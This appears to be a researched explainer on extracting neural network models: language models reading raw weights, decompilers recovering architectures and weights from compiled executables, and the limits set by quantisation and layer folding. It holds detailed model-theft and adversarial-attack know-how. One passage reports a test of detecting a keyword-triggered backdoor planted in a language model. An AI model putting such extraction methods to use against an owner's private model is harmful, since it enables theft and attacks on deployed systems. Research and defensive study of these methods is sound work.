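The game test was easier than it sounds, because the prompt labelled the input channels with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each first-layer weight belonged to a known square of the grid, as Goedecke (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Goedecke used three lines of Python to turn those weights into a heatmap, where Breakout's paddle appears as a line along the bottom and Pac-Man's maze is plainly visible. The first layer also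 holds 16,000 of the 17,253 weights, so understanding it means understanding most of the network. Similarly, Maier (2026) pointed out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the final weights of the image-generating networks are already close to pictures of the shapes, and noted that the two tests together rest on seven correct answers.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the tests within days. They gave each of the four game networks to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 three times. Each model named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the team shuffled the weights within each array, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the answers depended on the weights.

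Smaller models did less well. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports correct answers for three of the games, each after 46 to 65 minutes. Over 132 attempts with the same model, Goworek and colleagues counted 50 correct answers, compared with 17 out of 116 on shuffled weights. The effect is real but far weaker than three successes in a row suggest. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

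### Tracing the computation or recognising the dataset

Image classifiers are closer to the ResNet case, and their input channels are just red, green and blue. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained convolutional networks of about 125,000 parameters on five image datasets and gave every weight to Claude Opus 5.5 as text, rounded to three decimal places. Rounding changed accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points. Opus 5.5 had no tools, and the prompt did not name the dataset or its classes.

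Opus 5.5 correctly identified the training data of two networks as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 90% and 92% confidence. It found that the last layer's weights split the ten outputs into groups of four and six. In CIFAR-10's usual class order, these are the vehicles and the animals.

Ahmed then tested where the class names came from by renumbering the outputs, which moved the vehicles to positions 2, 4, 5 and 7 without affecting accuracy. Opus 5.5 found the group of four at its new positions but still concluded that the outputs followed the standard order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong. For example, it identified the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. A reader who had followed the visual features through the network would not have needed the order.

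In a second control, Ahmed scrambled the values within each array, which reduced the network's accuracy to 7.78%. Opus 5.5 correctly reported that the vehicle and animal groups had disappeared, but it did not detect the scrambling. It still guessed CIFAR-10, now with 45% confidence, citing in part how common the dataset is.

Opus 5.5 made larger errors on less well-known datasets. It mistook handwritten Japanese characters for MNIST digits, and fast-food photographs for CIFAR-10. One network sorted satellite images into six kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy, but Opus 5.5 described the images as animal photographs, with 70% confidence, and labelled the output for trees "frog".

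Opus 5.5 also did a lot of accurate arithmetic in the same sessions. PyTorch starts each running variance at 1 and by default keeps 90% of the old value at every training step. One network's variances were near 0.9³ = 0.729, and Opus 5.5 correctly inferred that its training had stopped after about three steps. It also described the Japanese characters as grey strokes. The prompt had called the input a colour image, in the same words used for CIFAR-10, so the weights must have changed the answer.

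Takehi and colleagues had described Astra as working out what each part of a network computes, whereas Ahmed describes Opus 5.5 as reading a network by combining local arithmetic with memories of public datasets. In several sessions, Opus 5.5 reported that it had read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. Even with this partial tracing, three of the four links it claimed between a feature and an output in the satellite network held up, but other claims failed. On a network that distinguished cats from dogs, it sampled 10 of 78 hidden units and concluded that the evidence was strongest at the top of the picture, but across all 78 the evidence was strongest in the second row.

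Ahmed's study does not establish what Astra does. Ahmed used a different language model, ran most tests only once and never asked for the output on a particular image, which would have tested tracing directly. Both controls also used the original wording of the question, which encouraged answers that named a well-known dataset.

Goworek and colleagues used new games to test Astra on networks it could not have seen. They trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole, and Astra found all nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier version of the network had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. Memory is unlikely to explain this result. But Astra wrongly reported that the player caught a mole by stepping on it, when the player had to stand there and choose the "do nothing" action. For a game about a falling asteroid, Astra described the layout almost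 perfectly, but it missed that the spaceship fired the bullets and called the game Frogger in all three runs.

The experiments suggest that the language models get some information from the numbers, mostly in layers connected directly to the input or output, and fill in the rest from familiar examples. This makes them poorly suited to copying a company's private classifier, which is likely to have unfamiliar classes in an unfamiliar order. Opus 5.5 made its most confident mistakes under those conditions.

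Tracing is possible in easier conditions. Astra had also written a Breakout network, in which only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate this network into an ordinary program. Both could analyse the weights with Python but could not run the network. Their programs each chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. A trained network of the same kind uses nearly all its weights, and they don't follow such a clear design.

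In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. The model first had to learn to multiply a table of weights by a list of inputs, and its accuracy stayed near 10% for about 2,000 training steps before jumping to 92%. When it had to work through several operations at once, it stuck at 45%, the score of a classifier that ignores the weights of those operations. Kabra and colleagues then split the calculation into five multiplications and let ordinary code do everything in between, and the model predicted the outputs of unseen networks with 99% accuracy. This result suggests that the difficulty lies in chaining many steps together, as deep networks do.

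A ResNet-50 has about 200 times as many parameters as Ahmed's classifiers, 1,500 times as many as the game networks and nearly 13,000 times as many as the transformers. Its weights would fill about 180 million characters if written out at seven characters each. The first layer, which is the easiest to interpret, holds only one in 2,700 of them. Following a single image through the network by hand would take about four billion multiplications. Kabra and colleagues expect their own method to require too much computation beyond a few million parameters.

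Goworek and colleagues also tried one task on two larger language models, with 190 million parameters each. They had trained one of them to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could open the weights as text files but could not run any code. It picked the poisoned model in 10 of 10 runs when the team had poisoned it throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they had poisoned it afterwards. The second result is not clearly better than guessing. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour. Someone who has recovered the shapes of a ResNet-50 does not have to read its weights as text, because they can run the model on sample images, as with any other checkpoint.

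## How is a model recovered after it has been compiled into machine code?

A deep-learning compiler turns a model into a program, called a model executable, that contains the network's operators as machine code along with its weights. An analyst who has only the raw weights must guess which operators use them. Since 2022, several research groups have built decompilers that recover the architecture from these programs, usually with the weights. Most of these tools run the program and record which memory addresses it reads and writes, because the addresses still follow the pattern of the original layers.

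### What the compiler does to a ResNet

*Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the compilers TVM and Glow turn a model's computation graph, often supplied as an ONNX file, into an executable. The compiler first simplifies the graph by fusing neighbouring operators, such as a convolution and the ReLU after it, into one step and merging batch normalisation into the convolution before it. Then it decides how to carry out each step on the chosen processor, including the order of the loops and the arrangement of the weights in memory. Finally, it generates the machine code, usually with one function (a self-contained block of instructions) for each operator or fused group.

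The compiled code contains no list of layers because the processor doesn't need one to run it. A convolution's stride therefore appears only as the distance between the addresses that a loop reads on successive iterations, and its channel count only as the number of iterations. A shortcut connection appears as a memory address passed to an addition. Developers can also strip the functions' names from the file.

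The ONNX file for ResNet-18 has 69 operators. Glow turned them into 39 functions with about 11,000 instructions, while TVM at its highest optimisation setting produced 204 functions with about 61,000. Some of these functions only manage memory and have no counterpart in the network.

Programs compiled with Microsoft's NNFusion leave more clues because they call a fixed library of mathematical routines. An analyst can recognise a convolution by the routine it calls and read its dimensions from the values passed to that routine. *LibSteal* (Zhang, Wang and Wu) describes TVM packages made up of three files that together leave little of the model to work out: the compiled functions, the weights, and a readable list of the connections between layers.

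### Finding the operators and their connections

Liu and colleagues built BTD ("Bin to DNN"), a decompiler for programs that run on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Given a compiled convolution, BTD tries to recover the convolution with its dimensions and weights, whereas an ordinary decompiler would produce nested loops of arithmetic in a language like C.

BTD first identifies which operators each function carries out. It splits instruction names into smaller pieces, so that `vmulps` and `mulps`, two instructions for multiplying floating-point numbers, share the piece `mulps`. A small neural network takes the pieces in order and predicts whether each type of operator is present (14 types for the Glow programs and 30 for the TVM ones). Several operators indicate a fused function, while a function with none only does housekeeping. Liu and colleagues trained the network on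 functions compiled from 15 public image classifiers, using labels supplied by the compilers.

Next, BTD works out how the operators connect. It runs the program under Intel Pin, a tool for observing running software, and records the addresses where each function reads its inputs and writes its output. If one function writes to an address that another reads from, BTD links the two. In a ResNet, the addition at the end of a block reads both the output of the block's last convolution and the output of whatever came before the block. BTD can therefore recover shortcuts that have no weights and so leave no trace in a bare checkpoint.

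An analyst can see every part of a compiled image classifier at work by running it on a single meaningless image. The classifier carries out the same operations on every image. Random noise passes through all the convolutions just as a photograph does, and each function reads the same weights from the same addresses. The input only has to have the right format, such as 224 × 224 pixels in three colours. Many other programs take different paths for different inputs, so an analyst may need a large collection of inputs to see every part at work. Copying a model from its answers also requires many inputs, usually ones that resemble the model's normal work, and these can be hard to find if the owner trained the model on private medical images.

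### Reading dimensions from a formula

The connections do not show the size of a kernel or the order of its weights. To find these, BTD derives a formula for a single output value of each complex operator. It records the instructions as they run, but a complete record of one convolution can be hundreds of gigabytes. BTD therefore keeps one iteration of the outermost loop, as long as that includes the full calculation of one output value. It then works backwards from the output and discards every instruction that did not contribute to it. For convolutions compiled by Glow, this reduced the average record from 12.5 million instructions to about 104,000.

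BTD then goes through the remaining instructions with symbols in place of numbers, a technique known as symbolic execution. It represents each number the program loaded by the address it came from. The resulting formula for a convolution is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, however the compiler arranges the instructions. BTD distinguishes inputs from weights using a prepared table that lists, for each compiler and operator, which of a function's arguments point to each.

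Liu and colleagues illustrate the next step with a tiny convolution. Its formula multiplies four input values by four weights, and the inputs lie 0, 4, 12 and 16 bytes from the first one. Each value takes up four bytes, so the input looks like this in memory:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **0** | **4** | 8 |
| Row 2 | **12** | **16** | 20 |
| Row 3 | 24 | 28 | 32 |

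The first two values are adjacent and followed by a gap, so the kernel is two values wide. BTD assumes square kernels, which makes it 2 × 2. The second row of the kernel starts 12 bytes after the first, and each value takes 4 bytes, so each row of the input holds three values and the input is 3 × 3. One output value uses four inputs, which is the number a 2 × 2 kernel covers in one channel, so there is only one input channel.

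BTD finds a convolution's padding by comparing the area the convolution reads with the output of the previous operator. For example, if the convolution read a 3 × 3 grid but the previous operator had produced only one value, the other eight values would be a border of zeros one pixel wide.

Stride follows from the sizes of the grids. For an input of height I, a kernel of height K, padding P and stride S, the output height is

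O = ⌊(I + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The first convolution of a ResNet turns a grid of 224 × 224 into one of 112 × 112 with a 7 × 7 kernel. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

112 = ⌊(217 + 2P) / S⌋ + 1, so ⌊(217 + 2P) / S⌋ = 111

A stride of one would require negative padding. With a stride of two, 217 + 2P must be 222 or 223, and the only whole-number solution is P = 3. A stride of three would need at least 58 pixels of padding on each side, which is implausibly large for a kernel seven pixels wide. The layer therefore has stride 2 and padding 3, as in the published design.

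The formula assumes equal padding on all sides. Padding of two pixels on one side and three on the other would also give an output of 112, so someone who knew only the grid sizes could make a copy whose kernels are shifted by a pixel. The addresses that the program reads can show which padding it uses.

Dividing the size of the memory area that holds the weights by the size of one kernel gives the number of kernels, which is 64 in this layer.

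The same reasoning distinguishes ResNet-50 v1 from v1.5, which have identical array names and shapes. The two versions differ in which convolution shrinks the grid at the start of the second stage, and anyone who can watch the program run will see which one does.

### Putting the weights back in order

BTD reads the weights straight from memory while the program runs, then arranges them according to the dimensions it has found. Compilers often store the weights in an unusual order, with numbers needed together side by side, because modern processors can multiply four, eight or more numbers with one instruction.

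BTD can work out how the compiler arranged the weights from the distances between their addresses. In one example from Liu and colleagues, an array of 256 × 128 × 3 × 3 weights, neighbouring positions in a kernel were 1,024 places apart and neighbouring input channels were 32 places apart. The compiler had divided the array into blocks of 32 input channels by 32 output channels, giving 1,024 weights for each kernel position. BTD can then use the block size to restore each weight to its original position in the array.

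### How well BTD recovered ResNet-18

Liu and colleagues tested BTD on 65 executables compiled from eight models with eight versions of TVM, Glow and NNFusion. BTD processed all of them in 60 hours and recovered 59 correctly. To check an image classifier, they rebuilt it in PyTorch, recompiled it with the same compiler, and compared its labels and confidence scores with the original executable's on 100 photographs.

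All six failures were copies of ResNet-18 compiled with TVM, three without optimisation and three with full optimisation. In each, BTD recovered 99.37% of the parameters and misread one convolution of about 73,000 weights. This was probably the first convolution of the second stage, the only one in ResNet-18 with 73,728 weights.

In the unoptimised programs, TVM had added a step that rearranged the input before this convolution, so the input addresses no longer reflected the kernel's shape. BTD inferred an array of 8.44 × 16 × 6 × 6. A layer cannot have 8.44 kernels, and BTD rejects dimensions that are not whole numbers. It then inferred from the neighbouring layers that the convolution had 64 input channels and 128 output channels. The formula for one output value contained 576 multiplications, or 9 for each of the 64 input channels, so the kernel had to be 3 × 3. With this correction, the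 recovered models matched the originals.

The fully optimised programs were harder to recover. In one convolution, BTD found the right dimensions but put the weights in the wrong order, because TVM had arranged them in a way that BTD's patterns did not cover. Liu and colleagues suspect that TVM's automatic tuning, which searches for the fastest arrangement, chose this one. BTD correctly read 33 other convolutions with this kind of optimised layout, but it did not detect its mistake here. Less than 1% of the parameters were wrong, yet the rebuilt network's predictions did not match the original's. The team corrected the error by consulting the original model, which someone copying it would not have.

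A recovered model also makes it easier to fool the original. Liu and colleagues spent 20 minutes producing adversarial examples, images altered so that the classifier mislabels them, for a fully optimised ResNet-18. They produced 228 using only the executable's outputs and 34,780, about 150 times as many, using the decompiled model. With white-box access, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the scores instead of searching by trial and error. Part of the gain may come from hardware, since the decompiled model could run on a graphics processor and the executable could not.

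### An overlap between BTD's training and test data

BTD's first step got almost perfect results in the original tests, but these may be too high because some of the training data also appeared in the test data. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was true of about 57.9% of the training data for TVM and 18.3% for Glow. Such overlap can occur because image classifiers share many standard layers, and the same layer with the same dimensions can compile to the same function.

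They removed the overlapping functions, retrained BTD's operator classifier with its default settings, and retested it. The table shows how often each tool correctly identified the operators in ResNet-18. Each range covers three versions of the compiler.

| Compiler and setting | BTD as first reported | BTD retrained without overlap | NeuroDeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, no optimisation | 99.8–100% | 35–77% | 100% |
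| TVM, full optimisation | 98.2–99.7% | 55–79% | 97–100% |
| Glow | 100% | 54–57% | 96–100% |

The size of the drop depends on how strict the scoring is. Li and colleagues count a function as correct only if every label is right. A more lenient score gives credit for each operator type the classifier correctly rules out, so mistaking one operator for another in a list of 20 still scores 90%. On that measure, the retrained classifier averaged between 94.6% and 98.5% across the six models they compared. The strict score is more useful here because a network with an addition in place of a multiplication will not work.

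The overlap matters less when the target is a standard ResNet, because an attacker could also train the classifier on functions from public ResNets, as Liu and colleagues in effect did. The retrained figures are a better guide to attacks on a company's own design, whose layers may not resemble anything in the training data. The weakness was also confined to naming the operators. After Li and colleagues corrected the names, BTD recovered the dimensions and weights of all the models.

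### What a language model adds

NeuroDeX, a decompiler built by Li and colleagues, uses a large language model to identify operators, so it needs no classifier trained for each compiler version. It first translates each function into C-like code with Ghidra, a general-purpose decompiler. It then gives the code to the language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main experiments, and asks which operator from a list of candidates the function implements.

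For TVM programs, NeuroDeX can narrow down which operation a function performs before the language model reads its code. TVM's functions check the dimensions of their data before they start, and the expected dimensions appear in the machine code. In one example, the checks required an input of 1 × 28 × 28 × 28 × 4 and an output of 1 × 112 × 28 × 28. A function with these sizes rearranges 28 groups of four channels into a single dimension of 112 channels. Sizes alone can also identify a convolution, but they can't distinguish addition from multiplication, so the language model has to read the code in those cases.

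GPT-4o also extracts some attributes. The averaging step at the end of a ResNet adds up 49 values and divides by 49, and a compiler replaces the division with multiplication by 0.020408. GPT-4o can infer a 7 × 7 window from the repeated constant. But on another network, where the constant was 0.00591716 (1/169), it incorrectly gave the window's width as 17 instead of 13.

NeuroDeX uses ordinary program analysis for the remaining steps. For max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, it records the real input and output and tries combinations of kernel size, stride and padding until a simulation gives exactly the same result. To separate the operations in a fused convolution, it checks where the extra inputs come from. If one is the output of an earlier operator, the function includes a shortcut. Otherwise, NeuroDeX follows that input through the instructions until it reaches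 a multiplication or an addition. It recovers connections and weights much as BTD does.

Li and colleagues tested NeuroDeX on 96 executables from 12 models, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-34; 88 of the executables stored their weights as ordinary floating-point numbers. NeuroDeX correctly named 99.22% of the operators in the TVM programs and 97.62% in the Glow programs. After the team fixed the remaining errors, the recovered networks gave the same labels as the executables, with almost identical confidence scores, on up to 500 test images. One exception was Inception v1, another image classifier, compiled with Glow. Its confidence scores differed and its labels agreed in 96.4% of cases. The team attributes these differences to precision lost in compilation.

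About 36% of the naming errors arose because the compiler had split one operator into several functions. These errors follow fixed patterns that NeuroDeX can match. Another 14% were wrong activation functions, which can be detected by comparing the intermediate values of the copy and the executable. The other half had no common cause, and someone had to read the code to correct them.

NeuroDeX was also faster than BTD. For a fully optimised ResNet-18 compiled with TVM, it named the operators and recovered their attributes in about two minutes, compared with about eleven for BTD. For the Glow version, NeuroDeX took about two minutes and BTD about forty. The choice of language model mattered for Glow, where the code contains fewer hints about sizes. GPT-4.1 named every operator in the Glow version of ResNet-18, but the smaller GPT-4o mini named only 31%. All of these language models are now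 well behind the best ones.

Ten of the 96 executables were for 64-bit ARM processors, the type in most phones, and NeuroDeX recovered those too. The tests covered image models almost exclusively. Li and colleagues knew of no mature way to compile a large language model into a stand-alone executable for a phone or similar device. The usual engines for running these models load the weights from a separate file, so someone copying the model would start from that file.

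### Quantised executables

The remaining eight executables came from four networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 and MnasNet), each quantised in two ways. On average, NeuroDeX's copies gave the same label as the executable for 72% of images, and the executable's label was among the copy's five highest-scoring classes for 86%.

NeuroDeX can read the stored integers from memory, but to turn them back into floating-point weights it has to multiply them by the right scale factors, which are harder to find. All layers share one factor in the first method, while in the second, TVM chooses a separate factor for each operator by running sample data through the network. Optimisation then mixes these separate factors with the program's other multiplications. NeuroDeX cannot reliably tell which are the scale factors, so it estimates them. It uses the executable to label a set of images, then keeps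 the recovered weights fixed and trains only the missing factors until the copy's outputs match those labels.

A single meaningless image is no longer enough here, but the 5,000 images used are still a small number. Li and colleagues also trained the same architecture from random weights on the same images, and it reached at most 0.6% agreement. The recovered integers therefore account for nearly all of the copy's success.

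The second method, with its hidden factors, gave better copies. All four networks reached at least 73.0% agreement, and the executable's label was among the copy's top five at least 96.4% of the time. With one shared factor, agreement fell as low as 26.4%. Li and colleagues explain that a single factor suits some layers badly and leaves the network's classes poorly separated, so small rounding differences change the answer more often. The smaller networks, MobileNetV2 and MnasNet, were affected most, while both ResNets gave fairly similar copies under either method. None of the eight copies was functionally equivalent to its original.

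### Missing files and unfamiliar devices

A copier may obtain only part of a compiled model. Zhang and colleagues' tool LibSteal uses only TVM's file of compiled functions. It doesn't have the weights or the list of connections, so it can recover at most the architecture. It reads the dimensions from the checks at the start of each function, generates every plausible layer with those dimensions, and picks the layer whose code is most similar to the function's. It then joins layers whose output and input sizes match.

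On ResNet-20, a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 images, LibSteal recovered 49 of 72 layers. It missed the rest because TVM writes only one function for identical layers, and the file does not show how many times the program calls it. ResNets are poor targets for this approach because they consist largely of repeated blocks. Zhang and colleagues trained the shortened network with the original settings and dataset, and it reached 83.92% accuracy, compared with 91.65% for the full design. An attacker would also need training data.

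BTD relies on x86, but phones and small devices mostly use other processors. Wu, Kim and colleagues (2022) presented *DnD*, a decompiler that also uses symbolic execution but works across processor types. They extracted models from real microcontrollers, the small chips that run appliances and sensors. Li and colleagues point out that DnD was tested on only three small models, because symbolic execution becomes slow on larger ones, and that it does not handle compiler optimisation well.

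Many devices run the model through an inference engine instead of compiling it, sometimes from a data file in the manufacturer's own format. The engine uses the same function for every convolution, so its code contains no information about the particular network. *NeuroScope* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) therefore ignores the code and records the numbers that enter and leave each operator. A neural network then infers the operator's type and attributes from these numbers. For example, if the output is the input with every negative value replaced by zero, the operator is a ReLU. The team trained this neural network on artificial data, so it needs no examples from the manufacturer's software.

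NeuroScope recovered the architectures of five networks, including ResNet-18, from three kinds of device. It also works on some accelerators, which are chips built to run neural networks quickly. An accelerator usually runs a group of operators as a unit, so an observer sees only the group's inputs and outputs. But the engine normally includes ordinary processor code for the same operators, in case the accelerator is unavailable. Wu and colleagues prevented the engine from using the accelerator, so the network ran on the processor, one visible operator at a time. The method fails on devices that cannot switch to the processor.

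### Graphics processors

Liu and colleagues left out graphics processors (GPUs) in 2022 because manufacturers disclose little about their instruction sets and tools for reading and observing GPU programs were missing or immature. They did not consider GPU programs harder in every respect, because TVM's GPU output at the time came with a runtime library containing detailed information about the model, while its x86 programs were standalone.

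The missing tools have begun to appear. *CuLifter* (2026) translates machine code for NVIDIA's GPUs into LLVM IR, a general form of program that existing analysis software can read. The hardest part is working out whether each stored value is a decimal number, an integer or a memory address, because GPU instructions contain little information about type. The tool covers several generations of NVIDIA chips, and the evaluation used 11,977 compiled GPU routines.

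NVIDIA also provides a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable instructions, but no public assembler, which does the reverse, for its recent data-centre chips. *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with $\mathbb{F}_2$ Linear Algebra* (2026) presents one that learned the encoding from 3,225 compiled files. When it reassembled the instructions from those files, all the machine code compared matched the original exactly. The tool is meant to help programmers speed up GPU code, but an assembler also lets an analyst modify a program, for instance to make it record what it does.

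Neither tool identifies operators or rebuilds a network. A GPU decompiler would still need to do both, as BTD and NeuroDeX do for ordinary processors, but for code that runs thousands of calculations in parallel. However, the obstacle Liu and colleagues described was mainly a shortage of tools, and that shortage is easing.

### How far to trust AI agents with the work

Language models can now do much more of an analysis than naming functions one at a time. But Hu, Fu and colleagues' survey of 48 papers, *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2026), calls the field immature because the models invent details and their results are hard to reproduce.

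*Decoding What iOS Location Services Send to Apple* (Leith, 2026) reports a detailed test of such errors. Leith asked two AI systems, Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex GPT Sol 5.6, to work out the structure of messages that an iPhone sends, using only Apple's machine code. The messages use Protocol Buffers, the same encoding as ONNX files, and the systems had to find the number, type and name of every field. Claude got 86% of 7,788 fields right and Codex 75%.

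A few mistakes caused most of the damage, because some fields contain whole messages with fields of their own, and an error near the top makes everything below it unreadable. One placeholder that Claude left in such a position made 697 fields unreadable. Most errors were hard to notice because the wrong structure still decoded the data into something that looked reasonable. Checking against real messages would not have helped much, since recorded traffic contained only about 11% of the possible fields, and almost 90% of the wrong fields never appeared in it.

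Leith had more success asking Claude to write an analysis tool instead. Leith compiled messages with known structures, required the tool to recover them exactly, and then used it on Apple's code. An analyst can test a neural network decompiler the same way, by compiling a public ResNet and checking whether the decompiler returns the right layers and weights.

Networks are also easier to check than messages, since every image passes through every operator. An analyst can run the copy and the executable on the same image and find the first layer where their values differ. One image may not expose every error, though. MobileNetV2 uses a version of ReLU that caps values at six, and a copy with an ordinary ReLU will match it until a value exceeds six. The analyst can recover the network with one meaningless image but needs a varied set to be confident that the copy is right.

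## Which parts of the original model cannot be recovered?

Preparing a trained network for use in an app permanently discards some of its original numbers. Merging layers removes the batch-normalisation values, and quantisation rounds the weights. The app's file also leaves out what only training requires, such as the training images. Someone who copies the file can usually still run the network much as the app does, so these losses matter mainly if they want to train it further.

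### Merged layers

After training, batch normalisation only multiplies and adds fixed numbers, so developers usually fold it into the weights and added constant of the preceding convolution before release. For a weight w and an added constant b, *Pruning and Quantization for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2021) gives the folded values, which amount to

w′ = wγ / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = β + (b − μ)γ / √(σ² + ε)

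Different originals can give the same result. Torchvision's ResNet convolutions have no added constant, so b is zero in this example:

| | Original A | Original B |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| γ | 1.5 | 1 |
| √(σ² + ε) | 3 | 1 |
| μ | 1 | 0.2 |
| β | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Folded weight w′ | 0.6 × 1.5 / 3 = **0.3** | 0.3 × 1 / 1 = **0.3** |
| Folded constant b′ | 0.7 − 1 × 1.5 / 3 = **0.2** | 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 / 1 = **0.2** |

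Someone who finds 0.3 and 0.2 in a file cannot work out which original model they came from, because any mean, any variance and any non-zero γ can be combined with a w and a β that produce those numbers. All of these networks give the same outputs, apart from rounding. The relative sizes of the weights within a kernel survive folding unless γ was zero, in which case every folded weight in the kernel is zero.

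ResNet-50 has 26,560 normalised channels with four values each, not counting the batch counters. Folding replaces the four values with one constant, which removes 79,680 numbers, or about 0.3% of the model's total. Some of the lost information never affected the outputs. Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalised channel by the same positive number changes nothing, because the normalisation divides it out (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*).

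### Rounded weights

Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, describe the usual method of quantisation, which needs two numbers besides the stored integers. The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z is the integer that represents zero. The stored integer q and the recovered weight ŵ are

q = round(w / s) + z

ŵ = s(q − z)

For weights, z is usually zero. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.137 / 0.02 = 6.85, which rounds to 7. Multiplying 7 by the scale gives 0.14. Every weight between 0.13 and 0.15 becomes 7, so nobody can recover the original 0.137 from the file.

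The rounding error is at most half a step, or 0.01 here. It is larger only when a weight is outside the range the integers can represent. Signed 8-bit integers stop at 127, so a weight of 3 would be recovered as 127 × 0.02 = 2.54. Developers can avoid this by choosing a scale that covers the largest weight, but that makes every step larger.

The lost precision rarely matters to someone copying the model, because the app also uses 0.14 rather than 0.137. The rounded network is usually almost as good as the original. Nagel and colleagues measured 69.57% accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-18 with 8-bit weights, against 69.68% at full precision. This is partly because many rounding errors cancel out. A 3 × 3 kernel across 64 channels adds up 576 products. If every input were 1 and every weight were too high by 0.01, the total would be too high by 5.76. If the errors were instead spread randomly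 and evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the total would typically be off by about 0.14.

Coarser rounding can leave the copier with a much less accurate network than the owner's original. With 4-bit weights, the best method in the same comparison reached only 54.67% accuracy, so someone who copied that file would not get the 69.68% accuracy of the original.

A quantised app often also rounds the values passed between layers, which an ordinary floating-point copy does not. Guyomard and colleagues left this rounding out of their copy of the SafetyCore model and saw no significant difference. They conclude that "quantization does not act as a security mechanism".

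All this assumes that the copier knows the scale. A LiteRT file includes it, but in a compiled program it can be hard to tell from other multipliers. Without the scale, the copier knows only the ratios between a layer's weights. If two weights are stored as the integers 7 and 14, the second is twice the first, but the weights could be 0.07 and 0.14 or 0.14 and 0.28.

In a plain chain of ReLU layers without bias terms, recovering the weights at the wrong scale would only rescale the final scores, without changing which class scores highest. In a ResNet, the same error can change the predictions because each block outputs F(x) + x. If the recovered weights in F are too large, the block might compute 2F(x) + x, which gives the shortcut x too little influence.

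However, an attacker has few scales to find. With one per layer, ResNet-18 has 21 scales for its 11.7 million weights. This helps to explain how Li and colleagues could estimate the scales from just 5,000 images, although their copies were only functionally similar to the originals.

### Different weights, same outputs

A copy can match the original's outputs on every input and still have different weights. Reordering channels leaves the outputs unchanged, as does scaling one channel up and reducing the next layer's weights to match.

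Deng, Shen and Xiong proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) that there are no other general rules of this kind for ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. Their proof covers rules that work for every setting of the weights and satisfy a technical smoothness condition. It does not rule out changes that work only for particular networks or that alter the number of channels. For example, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, which also preserves the outputs.

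Shortcuts restrict the reordering, because addition combines channels by position. Suppose a block's input is (3, 5) and its layers produce (1, 2), so its output is (4, 7). If a copier swaps the two channels in the layers but not in the shortcut, the result is (2, 1) + (3, 5) = (5, 6), which is wrong. Swapping both gives (7, 4), which has the right values in a new order. Every later layer that takes them as input must then use that order too. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the outputs stay the same if all the layers joined by shortcuts undergo the same change.

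ResNet-50 has 53 convolutions. The first two in each of the sixteen blocks feed only the next convolution, so a copier can reorder the output channels of these 32 independently. The other 21 share five orders, one for the network's first convolution and one for each of the four stages, which all blocks in that stage must follow. Each stage can have its own order because the shortcut into it contains a convolution, which can rearrange the channels. The same groups apply when rescaling channels.

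A copied file keeps the order and scale of its weights, but these may already differ from the ones the owner trained. Some developers rescale channels before quantising, which is called cross-layer equalisation. Nagel and colleagues report that MobileNetV2's accuracy fell from 71.72% to 0.12% when they quantised it to 8 bits, because channels with very different weights had to share a scale. Equalising the channels first raised accuracy to 69.91%. The scaling factors are calculated from the original weights, and the finished model does not need them.

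A copier cannot undo the rescaling by assuming that training kept the weights as small as possible. Many developers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should favour the smallest of the equivalent versions. But in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained 392-parameter digit classifiers with weight decay, and none reached the smallest version.

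These differences do not affect a copier who only runs the network, but an owner who compares a suspect copy with the original must allow for them. They can also affect further training, because two equivalent networks can give different outputs after the same training step. For example, two weights in a row of 0.3 and 0.5 turn an input of 1 into an output of 0.15, and so do weights of 0.6 and 0.25. Suppose a training step raises the output by changing each weight in proportion to its effect, with a step size of 0.1. The first pair becomes 0.35 and 0.53, with an output of 0.186, while the second becomes 0.625 and 0.31, with an output of 0.194.

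### What the file never contained

A deployed model does not include its training images, and a ResNet-50 file is far too small to hold them. Its 102 megabytes equal about 80 bytes for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, while a single uncompressed 224 × 224 colour image takes 150,528 bytes. The weights may still encode some details of individual images, but a thief cannot rebuild the dataset from them.

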